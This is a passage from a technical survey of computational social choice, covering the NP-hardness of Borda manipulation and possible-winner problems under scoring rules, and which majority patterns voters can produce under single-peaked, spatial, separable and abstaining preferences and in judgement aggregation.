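Baumeister, Roos and Rothe (2011), in *Computational Complexity of Two Variants of the Possible Winner Problem*, prove a version that controls placements as well as point totals. They keep the dummy in one fixed place, rotate the other candidates through the remaining places, and then make one swap. This lets them prescribe how many more times than c each rival takes each place, except last place, which is worth no points. Such ballots are useful even before the points have been chosen. They ask whether some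 rule in a given family would elect c after all votes are cast. For a family that includes Borda and veto, they prove this problem NP-complete when the input lists each distinct ballot once with its number of copies.

### Two manipulators under Borda

A single manipulator can easily work out how to vote in a Borda election. She ranks her favourite first and the others from the lowest current total to the highest. Whether two manipulators could find their ballots quickly was a well-known open problem until 2011, when two groups independently proved the problem NP-complete.

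Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, start from the following problem. Given whole numbers X₁, …, X_q that add up to q(q + 1), write the numbers 1 to q in two rows, each in some order, so that column i adds up to Xᵢ. For 3, 4 and 5, the rows 1 3 2 and 2 1 3 work. For 2, 2, 8 and 8 there is no solution, because both 2s would need 1 + 1 and each row contains only one 1. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved in 2004 that the problem is NP-complete.

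The election has q + 3 candidates: the manipulators' favourite p, a candidate aᵢ for each number Xᵢ, a strong rival b, and a dummy d. Pairs of votes, each pair raising one candidate relative to d, set the totals before the manipulators vote. At that point aᵢ leads p by 2(q + 2) − Xᵢ points, b leads p by 2(q + 2), and d trails p. Candidate p wins if no one finishes with more points.

For the numbers 3, 4 and 5, this takes 28 couples, or 56 voters.

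| | p | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manipulators vote | 140 | 147 | 146 | 145 | 150 | 112 |
| Points from p d a₂ a₃ a₁ b | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Points from p d a₃ a₁ a₂ b | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Final total** | **150** | **150** | **150** | **150** | **150** | **120** |

The manipulators have no slack at all, and the argument for this is general:

1. Candidate b starts 2(q + 2) points ahead of p, and two first places are worth exactly that many. So both manipulators must rank p first and b last.
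2. Candidate aᵢ can now collect at most Xᵢ points, and the sum of these limits is q(q + 1).
3. The places between p and b are worth 1 to q + 1 points, so the two ballots give (q + 1)(q + 2) points to d and the aᵢ together. The dummy can take at most 2(q + 1) of them, by coming second on both ballots. That leaves at least q(q + 1) for the others.
4. The limits add up to exactly this number. The dummy must therefore come second twice, and each aᵢ must collect exactly Xᵢ points.

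The points that the aᵢ receive on the two ballots are then the two rows of a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, any solution gives two such ballots. The reduction constructs 2(q + 1)(q + 4) existing ballots, so it takes polynomial time. If p has to win alone, it is enough to give p one extra point at the start.

Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger (2011), in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, use the same puzzle with only three existing ballots, but they need many dummies. They rank the aᵢ in the top quarter of each ballot and p three quarters of the way down. The positions of aᵢ on the three ballots add up to a constant plus 2q − Xᵢ, the number of points aᵢ can still gain without preventing p from winning. These limits add up to q(q − 1), the fewest points that q candidates can get from the two added ballots, so the aᵢ must fill the last q places on both.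 The dummies fill all the other places, in three blocks that rotate from ballot to ballot to keep their totals low.

Borda manipulation is thus hard with five voters in all. For two existing ballots, *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* gives a fast algorithm if each ballot counts once, and proves the problem NP-hard if one has a larger weight. Hardness for coalitions of a fixed size of three or more would follow from a conjecture about puzzles with more than two rows. Yu believed he had a proof, but he died in 2002, and nobody had proved the conjecture when Betzler and colleagues wrote their paper.

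The need for zero slack also helps to explain why most instances are easy. Davies and colleagues show that the manipulators can assign points to candidates before working out individual ballots. With k manipulators, each candidate gets k point values, and each value is used k times. Any such distribution can be split into proper ballots, by a matching argument. One of their two methods, Average Fit, assigns the largest values first and gives priority to the candidate who has room for the most points per remaining ballot. In 32,502 random elections with up to 128 candidates, it found the smallest possible coalition 99 per cent of the time. The older method, in which the manipulators vote one after another and each ranks the rivals in reverse of their current order, did so 75 per cent of the time.

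### Which scoring rules make possible winners hard to find?

Deciding whether a candidate c is a possible winner has a fast algorithm for plurality and veto, and is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule. A scoring rule is pure if its points for m + 1 candidates come from those for m candidates by inserting one more value somewhere in the list. All the rules in this section are pure.

Plurality is easy because only first places count. We put c first on every ballot that allows it, which gives her K first places. Each remaining ballot must put someone else first, and no candidate may be first on more than K ballots. Assigning the ballots under these limits is a network-flow problem. Veto works the same way with last places.

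Konczak and Lang originally claimed fast algorithms for all scoring rules. Xia and Conitzer corrected this with a hardness proof for rules that have three equal steps in a row followed by another drop, which includes Borda. Betzler and Dorn then settled nearly all the rest. They observed that a long list of points must contain either many different values or a long run of equal ones, and they built separate reductions for these cases. They showed that even 2-approval is hard. The only rule they left unresolved gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last place and 1 for everything between.

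Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, settled the case of that rule. Under it, a candidate's total is the number of voters plus her first places minus her last places, so a cap on her total limits how far her first places can exceed her last places. Their reduction is from hitting set, the problem of deciding whether some k elements include at least one from each set in a list.

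Each element has a candidate x who must come last at least once. On k of the ballots, any of these candidates can come last, and the elements whose candidates do so are the chosen ones. Every other x must come last on a ballot of her own, where she takes the last place that another candidate needed to balance a first place. That candidate then can't come first on the next ballot, so someone else must, and she in turn needs a last place on the ballot after that. This chain has one stage for each set, and each stage uses up the only first place that the element's representative for that set can take if c is to win. Each set also has a ballot on which the representative of one of its elements must come first. Only the representatives of chosen elements can still do so without preventing c from winning, so c can win exactly when some k elements hit every set.

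The necessary winner problem has fast algorithms for all scoring rules. To test whether a rival can overtake candidate c, we complete each ballot in the way that gives the rival the largest lead over c. We can complete each ballot independently because points add across ballots. If no rival can overtake c, then c is a necessary winner, and otherwise c is not.

Later work examines which kinds of incomplete ballot cause the hardness. In *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020) consider voters who rank some of the candidates and say nothing about the others. The classification stays the same, even if each ballot omits at most two candidates. Their proof starts from a single NP-complete problem, whereas the original proof used several and was spread over a number of papers.

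Voters can also sort all the candidates into ordered tiers, with no order inside a tier. For such votes, Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, gives a fast algorithm for all rules with two point values and proves that the problem is hard for all rules with at least four. The problem also becomes easy for the rule with points 2, 1, …, 1, 0.

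| Ballots | Plurality and veto | 2-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incomplete ranking | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A ranking of some candidates only | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ordered tiers | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Complete or entirely open (manipulation) | fast | fast | NP-complete |

Dey and Misra count the open comparisons on each ballot instead. If a rule's steps have at least two different sizes, as in Formula 1 and Eurovision, one open comparison per ballot is enough to make the problem NP-complete. Borda needs two, k-approval needs four for every fixed k ≥ 2, and the rule with points 2, 1, …, 1, 0 needs m − 1. Each open comparison moves a fixed number of points between two neighbours. If all the steps are equal, the transfers are too, and a network-flow algorithm can plan them, but this method fails when the steps differ in size.

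Restricting voters' opinions can also make the problem easier. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* gives fast algorithms for voters on a line under any rule that awards points to a fixed number of places, such as Eurovision's. If voters have different weights, however, the problem is NP-complete under Borda even with voters on a line and only four candidates.

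No such classification is known for manipulation. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) shows that manipulation is easy for every scoring rule with a constant number of different point values. The hardness of manipulating Borda therefore depends on its number of point values growing with the number of candidates. The paper also conjectures that no theorem divides all scoring rules into easy and NP-complete cases for manipulation.

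## What happens when voters may not cast every ranking?

McGarvey's and Debord's constructions assume that some voter will cast each ballot they require. Voters' rankings of tax rates or thermostat settings are more restricted. Some restrictions make majority cycles impossible, while McGarvey's theorem still holds under others that look just as severe.

### Candidates on a line

Suppose the candidates stand in a fixed order on a line, as tax rates do. A ranking is single-peaked if the candidates get steadily worse in each direction from the voter's favourite. Equivalently, the voter never ranks the middle one of any three candidates last. Duncan Black studied such preferences in 1948, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys later work.

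If the order on the line is a, b, c, nobody may cast acb or cab. McGarvey's construction for the cycle a→b→c→a then loses two of its six ballots:

| Arc | Ballots | Single-peaked? |
|---|---|---|
| a→b | abc, cab | cab is not |
| b→c | bca, abc | both are |
| c→a | cab, bca | cab is not |

Reordering the candidates on the line doesn't help. The ballots abc, bca and cab each put a different candidate last, so whichever candidate is in the middle is ranked last on one of them.

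No other construction can produce the cycle either. Suppose one majority ranks a above b and another ranks c above a. Any two majorities of the same electorate share a voter, and that voter ranks c above a above b. This puts the middle candidate last, so the ranking isn't single-peaked. The opposite cycle is impossible for the same reason. An odd number of voters rules out ties, and any tie-free graph with a cycle has a cycle of three, so the majorities always form a ranking. Elkind and colleagues prove that this ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Voters on a given line can therefore produce only eight of the 64 tie-free graphs on four candidates.

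When the voters are ordered by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is the winner. It beats every candidate to its left because the middle voter and everyone further right prefer it, and it beats every candidate to its right by the symmetric argument. The full majority ranking need not match any voter's ballot. For example, the ballots abcd, bcda and cbad are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, but their majority ranking is bcad.

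Hardness proofs that depend on majority cycles do not work for these voters. With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is the only best ranking under Kemeny's rule, and the Banks rule elects the top candidate in that ranking. Other problems stay hard. The table covers Young's rule, which elects the candidate who can beat or tie every other candidate after the fewest voters are removed, and several strategic voting problems.

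| Problem | Any rankings | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Kemeny ranking | NP-hard | fast |
| Decide whether a candidate wins under Young's rule | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | fast |
| Manipulate veto, weighted voters | NP-complete | fast |
| Manipulate Borda, two unweighted manipulators | NP-complete | fast |
| Manipulate Borda, weighted voters | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Manipulate instant runoff, weighted voters | NP-hard | NP-hard |
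| Make a candidate win under Borda by deleting voters | NP-complete | NP-hard |

In the manipulation problems, the manipulators must also cast single-peaked ballots. Toby Walsh asked in 2007 whether manipulation remains hard on single-peaked electorates, and showed that it does for instant runoff, even with three candidates, when only four rankings are available. The difficulty then lies in dividing the manipulators' weights among those rankings, and it does not depend on a majority cycle. *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* recounts that Faliszewski and others later studied a range of voting rules and reached a very different conclusion from Walsh's.

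Real ballots are rarely exactly single-peaked, and a few exceptions can make the problem hard again. For veto with weighted voters and m candidates, a fast algorithm exists as long as deleting at most m − 3 voters makes the rest single-peaked. Allowing one more exception makes the problem NP-complete. With five candidates, the limit is therefore two exceptions.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard when preferences are single-peaked on a tree, even though an odd number of voters with such preferences always produces a Condorcet winner. Trees generalise the line used in ordinary single-peaked preferences. To show the hardness, one can take any election and add a new candidate whom everybody ranks first. The ballots are then single-peaked on a star, the tree in which every other candidate is joined only to the new one. The new candidate beats everyone, but ranking the others is as hard as before.

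An odd number of voters always has a Condorcet winner if no three of them rank any three candidates as abc, bca and cab, ignoring the other candidates. This restriction is weaker than single-peakedness. Elkind and colleagues describe the profiles that satisfy it as the largest class with this guarantee that one can define by forbidding patterns among some of the voters and candidates.

### Candidates in a plane

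Suppose the voters and candidates are points in a plane, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová proved that such voters can produce any table of margins that all have the same parity, and that a fast algorithm finds suitable positions. Adding a second dimension therefore makes Debord's theorem hold in full again.

Placing the candidates on a circle shows why. They are all equally far from the centre, so a voter's ranking depends only on her direction from the centre, and voters in opposite directions have opposite rankings. Suppose also that no two of the lines joining pairs of candidates are parallel.

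Two voters can make a beat b. The line of points equally far from a and b passes through the centre, and the voters start on this line, on opposite sides of the centre and at equal distances from it. Both are indifferent between a and b, and they disagree about every other pair. Moving both very slightly in the direction from b to a makes them prefer a to b and changes none of their other preferences. This gives McGarvey's pair of votes again, so Debord's construction applies.

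For ten candidates, the voters around this circle use only 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings. A line allows 512, because the last place on a ballot must go to a candidate at either end of the line, the next-to-last place to a candidate at either end of what remains, and so on. Although the line allows more than five times as many ballots, it allows no cycles, while the circle allows every table of margins. The ballots on the circle also come in opposite pairs, whereas the only such pair on a line is the two rankings that run from one end to the other.

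Because any graph can arise, Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule are both NP-hard for voters in a plane, even if the input gives everyone's position. Escoffier and his co-authors also measured distance in two other ways, as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances and as the larger of the two. For these they proved a narrower theorem, about even margins on graphs whose arcs run only between two groups of candidates, but it is still enough to show that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard.

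The problem becomes easy if the output must also be a ranking that a voter somewhere in the plane could hold. Ten candidates form 45 pairs. Each pair has a line of points equally far from both candidates, and these 45 lines cut the plane into at most 1,036 regions. All voters in a region have the same ranking, so a program can try every region's ranking.

### Several decisions at once

Legislators often vote on several bills, so each candidate is a bundle of decisions. With two bills, the bundles are 11 (pass both), 10 (pass only the first), 01 (pass only the second) and 00 (reject both). A ranking is separable if the voter's preferences about any group of bills never depend on what happens to the others. A voter with a separable ranking who prefers 10 to 00 must also prefer 11 to 01. Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017), in *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*,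 count 8 separable rankings out of 24 for two bills, and 96 out of 40,320 for three.

If every voter's ranking is separable, the majority relation is separable too. The voters who prefer 10 to 00 also prefer 11 to 01, and no others do, so the two contests have the same margin. Likewise, the margin of 01 over 00 equals that of 11 over 10. Only the contests 11 against 00 and 10 against 01 are independent of all the others. The six contests therefore have four separate results, which allows 16 of the 64 tie-free graphs.

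Le Breton and Hollard (1996) proved in *Logrolling and a McGarvey theorem for separable tournaments* that, with enough voters, separable rankings can produce every separable tournament, for any number of yes-or-no bills. Vidu (1999) extended this in *An extension of a theorem on the aggregation of separable preferences* to exact margins, which must again all have the same parity, and to issues with more than two options.

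Vidu's proof replaces McGarvey's couple for one contest with a couple for each set of linked contests:

| Intended result | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 11 beats 00 | 10, 11, 00, 01 | 01, 11, 00, 10 |
| 11 beats 01 and 10 beats 00 | 10, 00, 11, 01 | 11, 01, 10, 00 |

All four ballots are separable, and the two voters in each row disagree about all the other pairs. With two bills there are four sets of linked contests, so eight voters are enough for any separable pattern, ties included. For k yes-or-no bills, 3ᵏ − 1 voters are enough. Three bills therefore need at most 26 voters, while McGarvey's construction on the eight possible outcomes could use 56.

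Three voters are enough for a cycle. Let their rankings be

- 11, 10, 01, 00
- 10, 00, 11, 01
- 01, 00, 11, 10

Each bill passes by two votes to one when the voters consider it alone. But the second and third voters form a majority that prefers rejecting both bills (00) to passing both (11). Those two voters can agree to each vote against the bill she likes in return for the defeat of the other bill, which she dislikes more strongly. Political scientists call this kind of vote trading logrolling. The bundle of majority decisions on each bill is the only possible Condorcet winner, so a cycle arises whenever another bundle beats it.

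Half of the 16 separable tournaments have no Condorcet winner. But Gehrlein and colleagues find that if each voter picks one of the eight rankings with equal probability, a large electorate has a Condorcet winner 83.3 per cent of the time. Without the restriction to these eight rankings, the figure for four candidates is 82.5 per cent.

### Voters who need not rank

In Shelah's theorem, voters' pairwise preferences may form cycles. These voters can produce every tie-free pattern unless all the patterns they may choose from are balanced, meaning that each candidate beats exactly half of the others.

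The exception arises because each candidate's margins on a balanced ballot add up to zero. Combining ballots preserves this, so no candidate can beat all the others. Kalai observed that the same limit applies to groups of candidates. The margins within a group cancel, so the group's margins against everyone outside it add up to zero. If there are no ties, every group must win some contests against outsiders and lose others.

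Balanced voters can produce every pattern that respects this limit, namely every tie-free pattern in which each arc lies on a cycle. The construction starts with an electorate that produces the cycle a→b→c→a and ties all other contests. Adding such triangles together gives longer cycles. For example, a→b→c→a and a→c→d→a together give a→b→c→d→a, because the two results between a and c cancel. Adding up a cycle through each arc then produces the whole pattern. With five candidates, balanced voters can produce 544 of the 1,024 tie-free patterns.

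If some allowed pattern is unbalanced, a smaller building block is available, an electorate in which x beats y and all other contests tie. Shelah finds it by averaging an allowed pattern over all the ways of renaming the candidates other than x and y. This ties every contest among those others and leaves three margins to adjust:

- the margin of x over y
- the margin of x over each of the others
- the margin of y over each of the others

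A suitable mixture of patterns makes the last two zero and leaves the first positive. The margins of x then add up to more than zero, so at least one unbalanced pattern is necessary. Shelah proved that one is also enough.

Suppose, for instance, that there are four candidates and every voter's preferences are some renaming of the pattern a→b→c→d→a with a→c and b→d. Here a beats two of the other three candidates, so the pattern is unbalanced. Each voter's preferences contain a cycle through all four candidates, but together these voters can produce every tie-free majority pattern, including those that match a ranking.

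Larson, Matteo and Shelah (2018), in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible with Possible Abstaining*, let voters abstain on some or all pairs. A voter is now balanced if each candidate wins as many of her comparisons as it loses. A voter is partisan if she prefers every member of some group to every outsider and has no other preferences, like someone who ticks the names she approves of. Abstention also lets the patterns include ties, and there are four cases:

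| Allowed voters | Patterns that majorities can produce |
|---|---|
| All abstain on everything | only the pattern with no arcs |
| All balanced | every pattern in which each arc lies on a cycle |
| All partisan | every pattern that sorts the candidates into tiers |
| Any other set closed under renaming | every pattern |

Partisan voters can't produce a cycle. A voter who includes both x and y in her group, or neither, has no effect on the contest between them. So x beats y exactly when more voters include x than y, and these counts put the candidates in order. A set of allowed patterns that contains both balanced and partisan ones falls in the last row, although neither kind alone could produce every majority pattern.

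The simplest example in the last row is the set of voters who have a preference on only one pair. One such voter for each arc can produce any pattern. McGarvey needed two voters per arc because his voters also had to rank everyone else.

### Majority votes on linked propositions

A ranking can also be treated as a list of answers to yes-or-no questions such as "is a above b?". The questions are linked, because someone who says yes to "a above b" and "b above c" must say yes to "a above c". Judgement aggregation studies majority votes on any set of linked propositions. In *Incoherent majorities*, Nehring and Pivato (2010) ask when such votes can produce every combination of answers, including inconsistent ones.

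Their test uses a solid like the linear ordering polytope. Each consistent set of answers becomes a point with one coordinate per proposition, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and these points are the corners of the solid. Majorities can produce every combination of yes and no decisions exactly when the origin lies strictly inside the solid. The average of the voters' points lies in the solid, and the signs of its coordinates give the majority decisions. If the origin is strictly inside, the solid contains points with every combination of signs.

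McGarvey's theorem for tie-free patterns follows quickly. Reversing a ranking changes the sign of every coordinate, so the solid is symmetric about the origin. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes a single coordinate, so the solid has full dimension. The origin is therefore strictly inside it. The same method gives a short proof of Shelah's theorem.

Every combination also arises when voters sort items into groups and the propositions say which pairs belong together. Suppose one voter puts items 1, 2 and 3 in one group, another puts only 1 and 2 together, and a third puts only 2 and 3 together. Majorities decide that 1 belongs with 2 and 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3. In general, majorities join exactly j chosen pairs if there is one voter for each chosen pair, who joins only that pair, and j − 1 voters who put everything in one group. Each chosen pair gets j of the 2j − 1 votes, and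 every other pair gets j − 1. If no pair should be joined, a single voter who keeps all the items apart is enough.

For the propositions "p", "q" and "p and q", majority voting can produce only five of the eight combinations of acceptance and rejection. Four of these are consistent. In the fifth, majorities accept p and accept q but reject "p and q", as happens when one voter accepts all three propositions, a second accepts only p and a third accepts only q. The other three combinations accept "p and q" while rejecting p, q or both. They are impossible because every voter who accepts "p and q" also accepts p and accepts q, so a majority for "p and q" guarantees a majority for each.

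If no voter may give both of two particular answers, the two can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share a voter. The same argument rules out majority cycles when the options lie on a line, because nobody may rank c above a and a above b if b is between a and c. It doesn't apply to unrestricted rankings, because a voter can give any two of the answers "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", but not all three.

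The absence of such conflicting pairs is not enough. Suppose each voter proposes a tree on N points, which is a network that connects all the points without loops, and N is at least four. Any two answers about individual links can then occur together in some tree. But every tree has N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 possible links, so the average link has the support of a fraction 2/N of the voters. That is at most half, so majorities can never accept every link. Balanced voters face a similar limit, since a total that is fixed on every ballot is also fixed in the average.

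The number of sets of answers voters may choose from matters much less than how widely those sets are spread. Nehring and Pivato show that, with K propositions, at least K + 1 different sets are needed to produce every combination of majority answers, and that 2K well-chosen ones are enough. For rankings of ten candidates, K is 45, so the 90 rankings around the circle match the larger figure. If the only rule is that nobody may reject both of the first two propositions, three quarters of all conceivable sets are still allowed, but majorities can't reject both propositions either.

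The number of voters needed is usually moderate. Nehring and Pivato show that about 2K voters are enough for grouping items and for several other natural problems. For some specially designed sets of allowed answers, though, the number grows faster than exponentially with K. Every combination is still possible in those cases, but only with an enormous electorate whose views are split in very exact proportions.
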